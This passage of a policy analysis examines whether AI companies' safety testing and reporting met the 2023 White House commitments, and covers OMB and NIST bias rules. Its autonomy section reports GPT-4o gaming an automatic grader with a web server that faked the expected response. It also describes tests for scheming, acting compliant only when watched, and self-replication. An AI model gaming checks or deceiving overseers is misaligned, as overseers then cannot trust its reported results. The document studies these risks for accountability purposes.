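| Gemini 1.0, December 2023 (later revised) | White House texts for outside tests, Shevlane's paper for Google's own | All three | Yes | Within other tests | Yes | Yes |
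| Claude 3, March 2024 | Responsible Scaling Policy, which "overlaps" with the White House texts | Biological only | Yes | Within other tests | Yes | Yes |
| Llama 3, July 2024 | MLCommons hazard list | Biological and chemical | Yes | Web search and running code | None reported | Hate speech only |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | Preparedness Framework for tests, White House commitments for publication | Biological only | Yes | Within other tests | Yes | Yes |
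| Amazon Nova, December 2024 | White House commitments for outside tests | All three, with few results | Yes, without results | A scenario on remote chemical mixing | None reported | Yes, without scores |

Tool use got the least attention as a separate risk. Meta measured some of it and found that Llama 3 405B complied with 10.4% of malicious prompts to run code. The July text also included a model's ability to control physical machines. Amazon's chemistry scenario was probably the closest any of the five companies came to addressing that.

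### GPT-4o's outside testers

OpenAI recruited more than 100 outside red-teamers, who came from 29 countries and spoke 45 languages between them. The group was broader than the roughly 50 people who tested GPT-4, many of whom had ties to English-speaking Western countries. The new group worked in four phases from early March to late June 2024. Ten people tried an early version in single exchanges, 30 tested a version with some safeguards, and 65 took part in each of the last two phases. In the final phase, testers held live voice conversations with near-final versions through the iPhone app.

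The testers looked for violent and sexual content, disinformation, bias, invasions of privacy, impersonation and copyright problems, among other things. Chemists and biologists took part, but OpenAI's list of subjects includes "natural science capabilities" and does not name weapons. The company covered weapons and hacking in separate tests under its Preparedness Framework.

In rare cases during testing, GPT-4o also unintentionally answered in an imitation of the user's voice, a problem that neither White House list includes. OpenAI added a program that compares the model's speech with a set of approved voices and cuts off the output if the speech doesn't match.

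### GPT-4o's risk scores

Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI scored the model in four categories.

| Category | Score | Main published evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Low | With ten attempts each, solved 19% of school-level challenges, 0% of university-level ones and 1% of professional ones |
| Biological threats | Low | A comparison of people with and without the model, and 69% on questions about practical laboratory problems |
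| Persuasion | Medium, by a small margin | Its text changed political opinions more than professional human writing in 3 of 12 comparisons |
| Autonomy | Low | Completed none of 100 trials of copying itself and gathering resources |

A model's overall risk score is its highest score in any category. GPT-4o counted as a medium risk because it narrowly reached that score for persuasion, which is in neither the July list nor section 3(k) of the order. On average, the model's text was no more persuasive than human writing, and its voice was rated low risk. In a study of more than 3,800 people, audio clips from GPT-4o were 78% as persuasive as clips made by humans, and a week later the effect had nearly disappeared.

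Under the framework, OpenAI also would not release a model that scored high until safeguards had lowered its score to medium. Ee and O'Brien had complained that the July commitments lacked such a rule.

The biology study improved on the one from January 2024, in which only the experts had a version of GPT-4 that didn't refuse. This time OpenAI randomly assigned both experts and novices to use the internet, the ordinary GPT-4o or a version trained not to refuse. A novice with the non-refusing version is close to the case the 2023 order described. Participants still only answered questions and did no laboratory work.

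OpenAI's framework defines this category as CBRN, but the card gives results only for biological threats. The low score therefore doesn't show whether GPT-4o could help someone make nerve gas or a dirty bomb, even though the July commitment named chemical and radiological risks.

### Tests of autonomy and deception

To test autonomy, OpenAI gave GPT-4o tasks such as setting up an open-source language model on a rented cloud server. The model completed some steps, like creating security keys and logging in, but wasted a lot of time on simple mistakes. A few attempts passed the automatic grader, though its score alone would have overstated the model's ability. When staff read those attempts, they found that the model had, for example, started a web server that gave the right kind of response without running the language model.

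Two outside organisations ran their own tests of GPT-4o. One was METR, which began as the team at the Alignment Research Center that tested GPT-4. METR gave a GPT-4o agent 86 tasks in software, machine learning, hacking, research and general computer use, compared the results with those of people working under different time limits, and found no significant increase in ability over GPT-4.

Apollo Research looked for scheming, which it defined as AI systems "gaming their oversight mechanisms as a means to achieve a goal". Scheming is very close to the order's third danger, evasion of human control, which the July commitments had left out. GPT-4o did well on written questions about what other people believe but poorly when it had to act on such knowledge, including in 33 scenarios where it would have had to follow its developers' wishes only while they were watching. Apollo thought it unlikely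 that GPT-4o was capable of catastrophic scheming, but it had made only a modest effort to get the best performance out of the model.

Both organisations did this work after OpenAI released the text version of GPT-4o in May 2024, so the results could not have informed the decision to release it. They could inform readers of the system card in August, and perhaps the later release of voice features. OpenAI did run its own Preparedness tests before launch.

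### GPT-4o's bias tests

Most of the bias tests concerned speech. To check whether GPT-4o performed worse for some speakers than others, OpenAI converted standard test questions into audio using 27 English voices from many countries, and compared the results with those for three of its official voices. Accuracy was slightly, but not significantly, lower for the varied voices. The model's refusals didn't appear to depend on the voice.

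OpenAI also checked whether the model would guess traits that can't be heard in a speaker's voice, such as intelligence or religion. It trained GPT-4o to refuse requests for such guesses and to answer cautiously when asked about an accent. The share of correct responses rose from 60% in an early version to 84% in the released one.

In five African languages, GPT-4o did much better than earlier models on school science questions. Its accuracy in Hausa was 75.4%, against 26.1% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 94.8% for GPT-4o itself in English. (The card's text gives lower figures for Hausa, which its own table lists under Amharic.)

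These tests cover quality of service and stereotyped guesses, but not decisions about jobs or loans. Anthropic did test Claude 3's decisions. For instance, it asked the model whether a patient should get priority for a kidney transplant, and varied the patient's age, gender and race to see if the answer changed.

### How far the tests differed

The companies put very different amounts of work into testing for weapons risks. Google had experts judge Gemini's answers to 50 hostile questions each on biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, and gave it more than 360 questions on chemical hazards. The results suggested that Gemini was unlikely to give out information that would lead to catastrophe. But Google described no comparison with people using a search engine, so the results are weak evidence of how much risk Gemini adds to what people can already find.

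Amazon hired a specialist for each field. The consulting firm Deloitte asked Nova 30 questions about biology and followed up on the worrying answers. Gabe Gomes's group at Carnegie Mellon University tested it on 39 hazardous chemicals, including chemical weapons. The group had also built the GPT-4 system for running experiments that a CNAS researcher cited in 2023 as an example of the dangers of tools. Another firm, Nemesys Insights, had eight experts plan an attack with radioactive cobalt and the smuggling of highly enriched uranium. The choice of specialists looks good, and the uranium scenario went beyond the July list. *The Amazon Nova Family of Models* describes these exercises but does not report the results of the biological, radiological or nuclear ones.

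Anthropic compared people who had Claude 3 with people who had only Google. Those using a version without safeguards were slightly more accurate and faster than the Google group, while those using a version with safeguards did no better. The company had decided in advance to treat a gain of more than 25% in accuracy among people below expert level as a warning sign, and the model stayed under that limit. Testing only the version with safeguards would have missed the effect, which shows why it mattered that the order's definition applied to models regardless of their safeguards.

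Meta had pairs of people with little or moderate training spend six hours planning a chemical or biological attack. Some pairs had only the internet, and others also had Llama 3, connected to web search and hundreds of scientific papers. Experts scored the plans and found no significant benefit from the model. Meta said it had calculated how many participants it needed, but it didn't report how many took part. It also didn't mention removing the model's refusals, which is an important gap because anyone can download the model's weights and retrain it.

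*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports a hacking study in which 62 volunteers attempted one challenge without Llama 3 and then a similar one with it. Practice on the first challenge might have helped them on the second, making the model look more useful than it was. Neither novices nor experts improved significantly even with this possible advantage, which makes the null result more convincing.

To test for self-replication, Anthropic gave Claude 3 five tasks, including writing a program that uses a language model to spread itself to unprotected computers. The warning threshold was passing at least half of the tasks, with a success rate of at least 10% on each. Claude did not reach it, failing at least three tasks. Google found that Gemini agents were not close to succeeding at most of its tasks in this area. Neither Meta nor Amazon reported a test of self-replication, although Amazon had started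 working with METR on how well people can control its models. The omission is more surprising for Meta, because Llama's weights were already online, so the model could have copied itself without stealing them.

### Whether the commitments caused the testing

The timing is consistent with the commitments having had an effect. All five reports came out after July 2023, and Google began working with its outside testers that year. The citations are also evidence of an effect, and Amazon's is the strongest because it named the commitments as the basis for its outside tests. But a company that tests for its own reasons still benefits from telling officials that it kept a promise, so a citation alone doesn't show that the promise changed anything.

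The main reason for doubt is that OpenAI had examined subjects corresponding to all five areas for GPT-4 before anyone signed the commitments. In July 2023, Anthropic published an account of about six months' work with biosecurity experts, most of which must have come before the White House announcement. It had also released a model card for Claude 2 earlier that month, so both companies were already testing and publishing.

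The 2023 order is even less likely to have prompted the tests, because it didn't require companies to run any and its main reporting threshold was above virtually all the models of the time. If anything, having to report results gave a company that feared bad ones a reason to test less. A developer's statement that it ran a test because the government wanted the result would be much better evidence, but companies' answers to the Commerce Department's survey, where such a statement might appear, are confidential.

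Safety frameworks are the main rival explanation. Anthropic adopted its framework two months after the July commitments, followed by OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Because the frameworks came later, the commitments may have encouraged the companies to write them. Other influences in the same months included the AI Safety Summit in Britain and the models' growing capabilities, which gave developers reason to worry regardless of what they had signed. The frameworks also contain thresholds and release rules that the White House text lacked, so they aren't simply a more detailed version of the July commitments.

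Cases where a company's framework differs from the White House list can help separate the explanations. Persuasion was in OpenAI's framework but not among the five July areas, and OpenAI tested it at length. Chemical and radiological risks were on the July list, but Anthropic assessed Claude 3 for catastrophic risk only from biology, hacking and autonomous replication. In both cases the tests are closer to the company's framework than to the White House list.

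*Gemini* contains the clearest example, because Google used two lists of risks for the same model. Its own staff tested persuasion, deception and situational awareness (whether a model notices facts about its own surroundings and can act on them), all taken from the paper by Shevlane and colleagues. Outside groups tested replication, CBRN, hacking and societal risks such as bias, which is nearly the same list as in the July commitments, with nuclear weapons added from the order. The White House texts probably affected what Google asked outsiders to examine, but there is little sign that they affected its internal tests.

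Three signers reported tests of self-replication and two did not, which also suggests that the promise was not the main cause of the testing. If it had been, companies that signed the same words should have tested roughly the same things. A comparison with companies that never signed would help, but it would be hard to interpret because companies that already valued testing were probably more willing to sign.

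On this evidence, the commitments probably made little difference to whether OpenAI and Anthropic tested for biological and hacking risks. They more plausibly led to some of the outside testing at Amazon and Google.

OpenAI cited the White House only as a reason for sharing its GPT-4o card, and gave its own framework as the reason for testing. A promise to publish can still improve testing, because a company may do better work if it expects outsiders to read about its tests and criticise weak ones. But this depends on how much the company discloses. OpenAI published many of its results, whereas Amazon, which gave a White House promise as its reason for testing, left out most of its results.

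### What later cards cite

Amazon changed its explanation for its weapons tests within a year. In *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (July 2025), the company attributed them to its own Frontier Model Safety Framework. It also disclosed more, publishing Nova Premier's results beside those of the older Nova Pro. The two models differed most on practical tests, such as finding errors in laboratory protocols. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) cites the same policy and adds a test in which the model had to recognise dangerous chemicals from pictures of their structure.

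A different promise, made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, helps explain the change. Sixteen companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for severe risks. Amazon published its framework in February 2025, the agreed deadline. Government pressure therefore still played a part, but the companies could now cite their own frameworks. Since January 2026, California law has also required the largest developers to publish such frameworks.

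Google had made a similar move by July 2025. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports tests for the dangers in Google's Frontier Safety Framework: hacking, CBRN, research on machine learning, and "deceptive alignment", in which a model hides its real aims from the people overseeing it. The last is close to the order's third danger. For models with new abilities or much better performance, Google also used outside testers, including "a government body" that it did not name.

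OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), it was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for hacking under the Preparedness Framework. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. This ability closely matches the cyber example in the 2023 order. Two years earlier, GPT-4o had solved 1% of professional hacking challenges. OpenAI (2026) revised the system card after release, adding updated alignment tests on 22 September and an appendix on always-on agents a week later.

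Anthropic still cites its Responsible Scaling Policy. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, lists the tests under that policy first. Part of its argument is that Opus 5 is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already assessed and released. Relying on this comparison saves work, but it makes the judgement of Opus 5 depend on the quality of the Fable 5 assessment.

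Anthropic released Fable 5 in two forms. The public version blocks some tasks in biology and hacking, while a version without those blocks, Claude Mythos 5, went to a few trusted partners. Anthropic did the same with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Releasing two versions is one way to preserve the defensive uses of hacking that the White House pointed out in July 2023.

Under the third version of its policy, Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports, which assess the catastrophic risk from its AI systems and the measures it has taken to reduce that risk. The first report is more than 100 pages long and includes a section on the security of model weights. Anthropic redacted one appendix completely.

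## Whether companies tested what they had promised

Sixteen companies signed the White House commitments, but only some published detailed safety reports. In August 2025, Wang and other researchers at Brown, Harvard and Stanford published an assessment of all sixteen.

### How the researchers scored the companies

The researchers scored 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators, for a total of 480 scores. A company passed an indicator if it had published enough evidence by 31 December 2024 to show that it was keeping that part of its promise. The researchers read model cards, blog posts and company policies, then used the AI search service Perplexity to look for anything they had missed. They ignored leaks, news reports and outside analysis. When an indicator concerned a particular model, they scored the company's flagship, such as OpenAI's o1 or Amazon's Nova.

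Two of the researchers independently scored every indicator. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the other 117. If the two had passed companies at random, at the same rate as in the final scores, they would have agreed about half the time. Their agreement was much higher than that, but many of the results still depended on judgement. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments.

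### The results

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, meeting 25 of the 30 indicators (83%), and Apple scored lowest, meeting four (13%). Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while the eight that signed that September averaged 45%. Both groups had signed more than 15 months before the cut-off, so Wang and colleagues suspected that the first group's existing business practices fitted the commitments better.

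Companies did worse on testing than overall, averaging 35% on the three red-teaming indicators. Seven showed that their own staff had tested for a suitable range of risks, and eight showed that outsiders had tested their models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic passed the indicator for covering all five risk areas. The table shows the July signers.

| Company | Overall score | Red-teaming by staff | Red-teaming by outsiders | All five risk areas | What the researchers found missing |
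|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Anthropic | 80% | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Google | 77% | Yes | Yes | No | Tool use |
| Microsoft | 73% | Yes | No | No | Self-replication |
| Amazon | 67% | Yes | No | No | Tool use and self-replication |
| Meta | 67% | Yes | Yes | No | Tool use and self-replication |
| Inflection | 37% | No | No | No | Part of the list, with CBRN work still expanding |

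The finding on self-replication is convincing for Amazon and Meta, since neither reported such a test in its main 2024 safety report. The finding on tool use is much less convincing. For Meta, the researchers cited a 2023 overview of its policies, but in July 2024 Meta published figures on how often Llama 3 complied with malicious requests to run code.

Google's failure is also debatable. It failed for not covering tool use, but both Google and Anthropic had tested tool use only as part of other tests, such as those for hacking. The note explaining Anthropic's pass mentions national security, CBRN, and trust and safety, but not tool use or self-replication. Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for self-replication, but a consistent standard on tool use would probably have given both companies the same result.

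Amazon has the best case for a higher score. Wang and colleagues found "no relevant evidence" that outsiders had red-teamed its models, although Amazon's Nova report described external red-teaming. The researchers mentioned this work under another indicator, where they marked Amazon down for not publishing the results. Correcting this would raise Amazon's overall score only from 67% to 70%, but would double its red-teaming score from one indicator to two.

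Other companies passed the same indicator on weak evidence. Cohere, Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI each got the point for taking part in the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge, a public event at DEF CON in August 2023. At the time, Cohere, Nvidia and Stability AI had not released the models the study scored them on.

### What a low score means

A company could test a model thoroughly, publish nothing about the tests and score zero. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and point out that companies promised to publish information only in commitment 6, on public reports. A low score on red-teaming therefore shows that outsiders can't confirm the testing, but the company may still have done it.

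Companies have the best excuse for silence about the security of model weights, because a detailed account of their defences could help a thief. They scored lowest on this subject, and the paper gives two averages for it, 17% in the summary and 22.9% in the results. The difference comes entirely from Palantir. In the detailed tables, the researchers gave Palantir all three points by default because, as far as they knew, it did not develop frontier models. Counting Palantir as zero gives 17%. Leaving it out makes more sense, and the other 15 companies then have 8 of 45 possible points, or about 18%.

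The same practice raised the overall average. Eight companies, including Anthropic, received four points each for labelling AI-generated sound and images because their flagship products generated neither. Without those points and Palantir's three, companies would have earned on average about 50% of the available points instead of 53%.

A company may also have received a zero for a model it had never promised to test. For example, the researchers scored Microsoft on Phi-4, a small model that the company could reasonably say the commitments didn't cover.

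The companies' record on commitment 6 is harder to excuse because they had promised to publish. The researchers judged that only Anthropic, IBM, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI published the results of their adversarial tests. Amazon, Google and Meta described their methods but left out the results.

An earlier check relied on companies' own accounts. A year after the July announcement, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signers what they had done, and all but Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues, she found some progress on red-teaming and watermarking but less on sharing information and public reporting. Companies can judge themselves generously. Meta said it had kept its promise to share information on risks by publishing material about its models, but Wang and colleagues gave credit only for sharing beyond what was already public.

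Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments specify what evidence would count as success, suit each company's role in the industry, and require regular public reports. Two disputes in early 2025, after the period they studied, show what can happen without such rules.

### Google and the missing Gemini report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 as its most capable model yet, but without a model card. In a Fortune article on 9 April, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, Nolan and Kahn (2025) described this as an apparent violation of Google's July 2023 promise to publish reports on major new models. They thought the promise almost certainly covered the model, and noted that Google had since made similar promises under a G7 code of conduct and at the Seoul summit.

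Google told Fortune on 2 April that it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before release and that a report was "forthcoming". According to All Global News' *Gemini AI Release vs. Safety Reports*, Tulsee Doshi of Google told TechCrunch that there was no model card because the release was "experimental". Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that when a six-page card appeared in mid-April, a spokesperson called any suggestion that Google had broken its commitments "inaccurate".

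Google said in its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) that it would publish one detailed technical report per model family, after the models became generally available, and separate reports on dangerous capabilities at regular intervals. Gülen (2025) noted in *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* that Google's rivals did not wait for a model to leave the experimental stage before publishing their reports. Google published a longer report in late June, about three months after the first release.

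Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology called the April card "meager". It lacked important results, such as whether testers could trick the model into giving instructions for a biological weapon. He thought that either Google had not finished testing its best model before releasing it, or it had finished and was holding back the results until the full launch. He also worried that one report per model family would leave out specialised versions, which can behave quite differently from the model they are based on.

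The "experimental" label is a weak defence because the July commitments cover public releases, with no exception for previews, and Google was offering this preview widely to American college students.

Google's better argument is that commitment 6 requires a report on each significant release but sets no deadline. On a literal reading, Google kept the commitment by publishing a report in June on a model it released in March. Some delay could also improve testing, because staff who have to publish everything on launch day may rush the tests or skip the slow ones.

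The promised reports were supposed to include the tests a company used to decide whether a model was fit to deploy. A company that had run those tests would have the results before release, and users need warnings when they start using a model, not three months later. Google probably did what its reporting promise literally required but defeated much of its purpose. A fixed deadline, such as one month after release, would have left time for careful writing and made the promise much easier to check.

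It matters more whether Google finished testing Gemini 2.5 before releasing it. Google said it had tested the model before the release, but outsiders can't tell from a late report when the tests took place. In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers raised the issue in an open letter published by the campaign group PauseAI, citing the Seoul commitments rather than the White House ones. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, reports that they asked Google to define deployment as the moment a model becomes publicly accessible, to publish safety reports on a set timeline, and to name its outside testers. Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments and that the UK AI Security Institute had tested Gemini 2.5. But it had told Time magazine that the institute received the model only after the March release.

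In April 2025, OpenAI declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 on different grounds, saying it was "not a frontier model" because its reasoning models scored higher on many benchmarks. This was consistent with the White House commitments, which did not require a company to report on a model weaker than its best. But OpenAI advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, so the published tests of GPT-4o could not show whether GPT-4.1 had crossed any of OpenAI's risk thresholds.

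### Anthropic's web page

In November 2024 Anthropic published a web page listing 72 promises it had made over the previous 16 months. Swift (2024) reported in *Anthropic publishes voluntary commitments hub in effort to spur standard-setting dialogue* that the company's policy chief hoped the page might lead to common industry standards. Wang and colleagues later praised the page as a model for other companies, because it linked each promise to what Anthropic had done about it.

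Anthropic removed its 2023 White House commitments from its website around the end of February 2025. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, noticed the change. OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website* reports that the deleted commitments included promises to share information about risks and to study bias. A separate set of Biden-era promises, on AI-generated sexual images, stayed up.

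Anthropic told TechCrunch that it remained "committed to the voluntary AI commitments established under the Biden Administration", in a statement reprinted in All Global News' *Anthropic Removes Biden AI Policy Commitments*. It said that its progress was still on the site and that it would add a section showing where its work matched the commitments. Jack Clark, one of its founders, also said the company still intended to honour them, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). Neither statement explained why Anthropic had removed the text.

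By 28 August 2025, Anthropic had restored the commitments to the page, as the fourth of eight entries in a list at the end. This supports its claim that it had not abandoned them. But the notes under its risk assessments and public reports cited the G7 code and the Seoul pledges, not the White House text, so readers could not tell which of Anthropic's practices were meant to fulfil the White House commitments.

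Anthropic continued to publish system cards and test for dangerous capabilities, so the deletion was more a failure of record-keeping than evidence of a broken promise. Still, a voluntary commitment depends on outsiders remembering it and asking about it, which is harder when the company takes the text down.

### Whether the commitments still apply

The commitments outlasted the 2023 order and still appear to be in force. In 2025, Google and Anthropic said they were keeping their promises.

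Among American regulations, California's frontier AI law, SB 53, comes closest to one that could replace the commitments. Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for that law and other regulations in December 2025. The framework covers hacking, CBRN threats, sabotage and loss of control, and harmful manipulation, but not bias. A company could argue that the law released it from its promises on weapons and hacking, but it could hardly argue that the law released it from the commitments as a whole.

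Nobody is responsible for settling such an argument or for checking compliance in the meantime. The scores from Wang and colleagues stop at the end of 2024, so they don't cover Gemini 2.5 Pro or the much more capable models that companies released in 2026.

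## Bias and societal harms beside the weapons risks

In July 2023, companies promised to test their AI for a list of risks that included bias, biological weapons and hacking. Three months later, Biden's Executive Order 14110 covered bias separately from the other two. It required developers of the largest models to report on weapons and hacking risks, and it required federal agencies to address discrimination in uses of AI such as hiring, housing and public benefits.

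### What companies promised about bias and privacy

Bias appears in the White House text's testing list, in commitment 6 on public reports, and in commitment 7 on research. Commitment 7 also covers privacy and the protection of children. The testing list does not name privacy, although a company could count it among the "societal risks" there.

The testing promise covers only models beyond the industry frontier, but Commitment 7 doesn't refer to particular models, so even a company with modest models had to make this research a priority. However, it is very hard to show that a company has failed to "prioritize" something, and one paper a year might be enough to comply.

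EPIC wanted Congress and regulators to ensure that "the use of AI is fair, transparent, and protects individuals' privacy and civil rights". That wording focuses on how people use AI systems, as do most of the order's civil rights provisions.

### The order's civil rights provisions

Sections 6 to 9 of the White House order cover workers, civil rights, consumers and privacy. Many of the tasks concern a specific kind of decision about a person:

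- The Attorney General had a year to report on AI in sentencing, bail, parole, police surveillance, crime forecasting and prisons.
- The health and agriculture departments had 180 days to address how states and local governments use software to run benefit programmes, including how people could appeal to a human reviewer.
- The Labor Department had a year to advise federal contractors on avoiding discrimination when they hire with AI.
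- The housing department had 180 days to explain how tenant screening software can break the law, for example through its use of eviction and criminal records.
- The health department had a year to set up a programme for tracking clinical errors caused by AI, including harm from bias.
- The White House budget office had to identify the personal data that agencies buy, including from data brokers.

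In the order, Biden only "encouraged" the consumer finance and housing finance regulators to consider making lenders check their underwriting models for bias. The order's definition of an agency leaves out independent regulators like these.

None of these tasks applied to a company just because it had trained a powerful model. The order's definition of red-teaming includes looking for "harmful or discriminatory outputs", so a bias test could count, but bias was not among the four subjects on the interim reporting list. NIST could have added bias later through its guidance, since developers would eventually have had to report tests based on that guidance. Instead, NIST covered bias in a separate document, which it wrote under a different paragraph of the order that did not trigger reporting.

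Bias also fits badly into the definition in section 3(k), which concerns "high levels of performance" at dangerous tasks. A medical model that gives worse advice to women is performing its task badly, so officials could not easily have added such bias to the definition, even though its list of dangers was open-ended. A model that is very good at picking out members of an ethnic group for persecution might be an exception.

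### The budget office's rules for agencies

The order's most detailed rules on discrimination came from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how federal agencies are run. It published a draft in November 2023 and received 208 written comments, according to OMB's *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024). The final version, OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), came out on 28 March 2024, the deadline Biden had set.

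OMB defined two categories of AI use. A use is "rights-impacting" if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on someone's civil rights, equal opportunities or access to important services. It is "safety-impacting" if it could significantly affect human life, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets. OMB also listed 14 groups of uses, such as screening tenants and assessing asylum seekers, that agencies had to presume were rights-impacting, and another 14, such as controlling dams, that they had to presume were safety-impacting. Medical diagnosis is on both lists.

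If an agency uses a language model to rank job applicants, the use is rights-impacting. If it uses the same model to control chemical treatment at a waterworks, the use is safety-impacting, and if it uses the model to draft press releases, the use is probably neither. By contrast, whether a model is a dual-use foundation model under section 3(k) doesn't depend on the job the agency gives it.

OMB's rules also apply regardless of a model's size. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025), a law review article, gives the example of a Department of Veterans Affairs score that rates patients' health risks. The score uses logistic regression, a simple statistical method that needs far fewer than the "tens of billions" of parameters in section 3(k), but a model this small can still influence who gets care.

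Agencies had to assess the effects of both kinds of use, test the AI in realistic conditions, have someone outside the development team review it, and keep monitoring it. For rights-impacting uses, they also had to check whether the AI worked significantly worse for some demographic groups. They had to consult affected communities, tell people about decisions that went against them, and, where practicable, offer an appeal and a way to opt out.

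Comparing groups can reveal problems that an overall score hides. If a fraud detector wrongly flags 20 of 1,000 honest claimants under 65 and 60 of 1,000 over 65, the overall rate of false alarms is 4%. That might look acceptable, but the older claimants are three times as likely to be wrongly flagged. OMB didn't specify how large a gap had to be to count as "significant", so agencies faced much the same difficulty as anyone interpreting "substantially" in section 3(k).

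OMB gave agencies until 1 December 2024 to comply or stop using the AI. This was stricter than anything Biden required for weapons risks, since the Commerce Department could demand test results but couldn't stop a company from releasing a model. But an agency could ask for an extension of up to a year, and its chief AI officer could waive a requirement that would increase risks overall or seriously impede critical operations. The rules did not apply to AI in national security systems or to private landlords and employers, and intelligence agencies were exempt from the minimum practices.

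OMB's advice on buying AI linked the two kinds of risk. It encouraged agencies to require test results from vendors of generative AI, "particularly for dual-use foundation models", and its examples included red-teaming for discriminatory and misleading outputs. An agency could therefore have required a developer to share bias results for a dual-use model that the developer did not have to share with the Commerce Department, but the advice did not oblige agencies to do so.

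### NIST's list of twelve risks

In July 2024 NIST again listed weapons and bias together, in *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), also called AI 600-1. This voluntary guide to generative AI supplements the 2023 framework and covers twelve risks. They are listed alphabetically, with CBRN information first and harmful bias sixth, so the order doesn't show NIST's priorities. The others include false statements, loss of privacy, environmental damage, hacking and sexual images of children.

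NIST had much better evidence for bias than for weapons. It reported that image generators underrepresented women and racial minorities when asked for pictures of chief executives, doctors, lawyers or judges, and that language models could perform worse in some dialects and in languages other than English. On weapons, NIST wrote mainly about what AI "may" do in the future. It acknowledged that recent studies had found language models gave little more help than a search engine, and linked to the RAND and OpenAI experiments of January 2024.

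This is hard to reconcile with NIST's statement that it had included only risks with an "existing empirical evidence base". The evidence on weapons mostly suggested that the risk was still small, but NIST kept the category and advised people to monitor it. That seems sensible, given how much harm one successful attack could do. Evasion of human control, the third danger in section 3(k), is not among the twelve risks, perhaps because NIST considered it too speculative.

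In a footnote, NIST suggested grouping the risks by cause, with bias under technical faults in the model and weapons under misuse by people. Biden had assigned responsibility in nearly the opposite way, with developers reporting on weapons and agencies policing discrimination in particular uses.

Both arrangements can make sense because a harm isn't always best prevented at its source. A developer can test a model for weapons knowledge before release, while it can still hold the model back. But the developer can't know every job the model will do, and a bias that hardly matters in a story generator could be illegal in a hiring tool. The agency or employer using the model knows which decision it is making and who is affected, but it usually can't retrain the model and may lack the data or expertise to find out why the model treats two groups differently.

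NIST also considered what to compare a biased model with. If a chatbot answers well in English and badly in Hausa, the difference is easy to measure, but Hausa speakers might still be better off with the chatbot than with nothing. To avoid this argument, NIST chose examples in which AI left someone worse off than they would have been without it. This resembles the marginal-risk approach to weapons.

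The NIST guide's definition of a dual-use foundation model is confusing because it quotes only the first four conditions of the order's definition and omits the part about dangerous abilities. Under that wording, almost any large general-purpose model would qualify.

### Whether to separate the two agendas

Civil rights groups cared more about whether anyone could enforce the rules than about where bias appeared on a list. EPIC thought voluntary promises were not enough. The American Civil Liberties Union welcomed OMB's 2024 rules, but objected that harmful uses of AI by national security agencies and state governments remained largely unchecked. Vice President Harris had argued for treating present and catastrophic harms together.

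The British government sought a clearer division between bias and security risks. In February 2025 it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It wanted the institute to concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons and cyberattacks.

There are good practical reasons to handle bias and weapons risks separately. A virologist with a security clearance is qualified to judge whether a model gives useful advice about a pathogen, but has no special knowledge of employment law. Some results of tests for weapons risks have to stay secret, whereas people who have lost a job or a benefit need to know how the system assessed them. Politicians also disagree far more about what counts as bias than about whether chatbots should be prevented from helping people make nerve gas, so a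 combined programme may lose support for both. Mehra, for example, cited the order's attention to discrimination as a reason to doubt that it belonged under a defence law.

But separation can leave developers with too little responsibility for bias. NIST warned of "algorithmic monocultures", in which many organisations rely on the same model and so make the same mistakes. Suppose ten employers each have a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting a good applicant. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject her is 0.2¹⁰, or about 1 in 10 million. If they all use the same model and it makes the same mistake each time, the chance is 20%. The applicant could therefore be rejected by every employer even if each one's error rate is acceptable.

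Developers could reasonably test for general patterns of bias and publish the results, while customers test for discrimination in their own decisions. The July commitments and OMB's rules together came fairly close to this split for federal agencies. But the 2023 order mostly offered private employers and landlords guidance on existing laws.

### Discrimination rules after January 2025

Trump's revocation of the order did not by itself end OMB's 2024 rules. The AI in Government Act of 2020 had already required OMB to issue such guidance, including on how agencies should reduce bias. On 3 April 2025 the Trump administration replaced the 2024 rules with OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025).

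The new version combines rights-impacting and safety-impacting uses in one category, "high-impact AI". Its minimum practices still protect civil rights, but in less detail.

| Requirement | March 2024 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the effects before use | Yes | Yes, including effects on civil rights |
| Compare results between demographic groups | Yes, for rights-impacting uses | No separate requirement |
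| Consult the public | Yes, including affected communities | Let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate |
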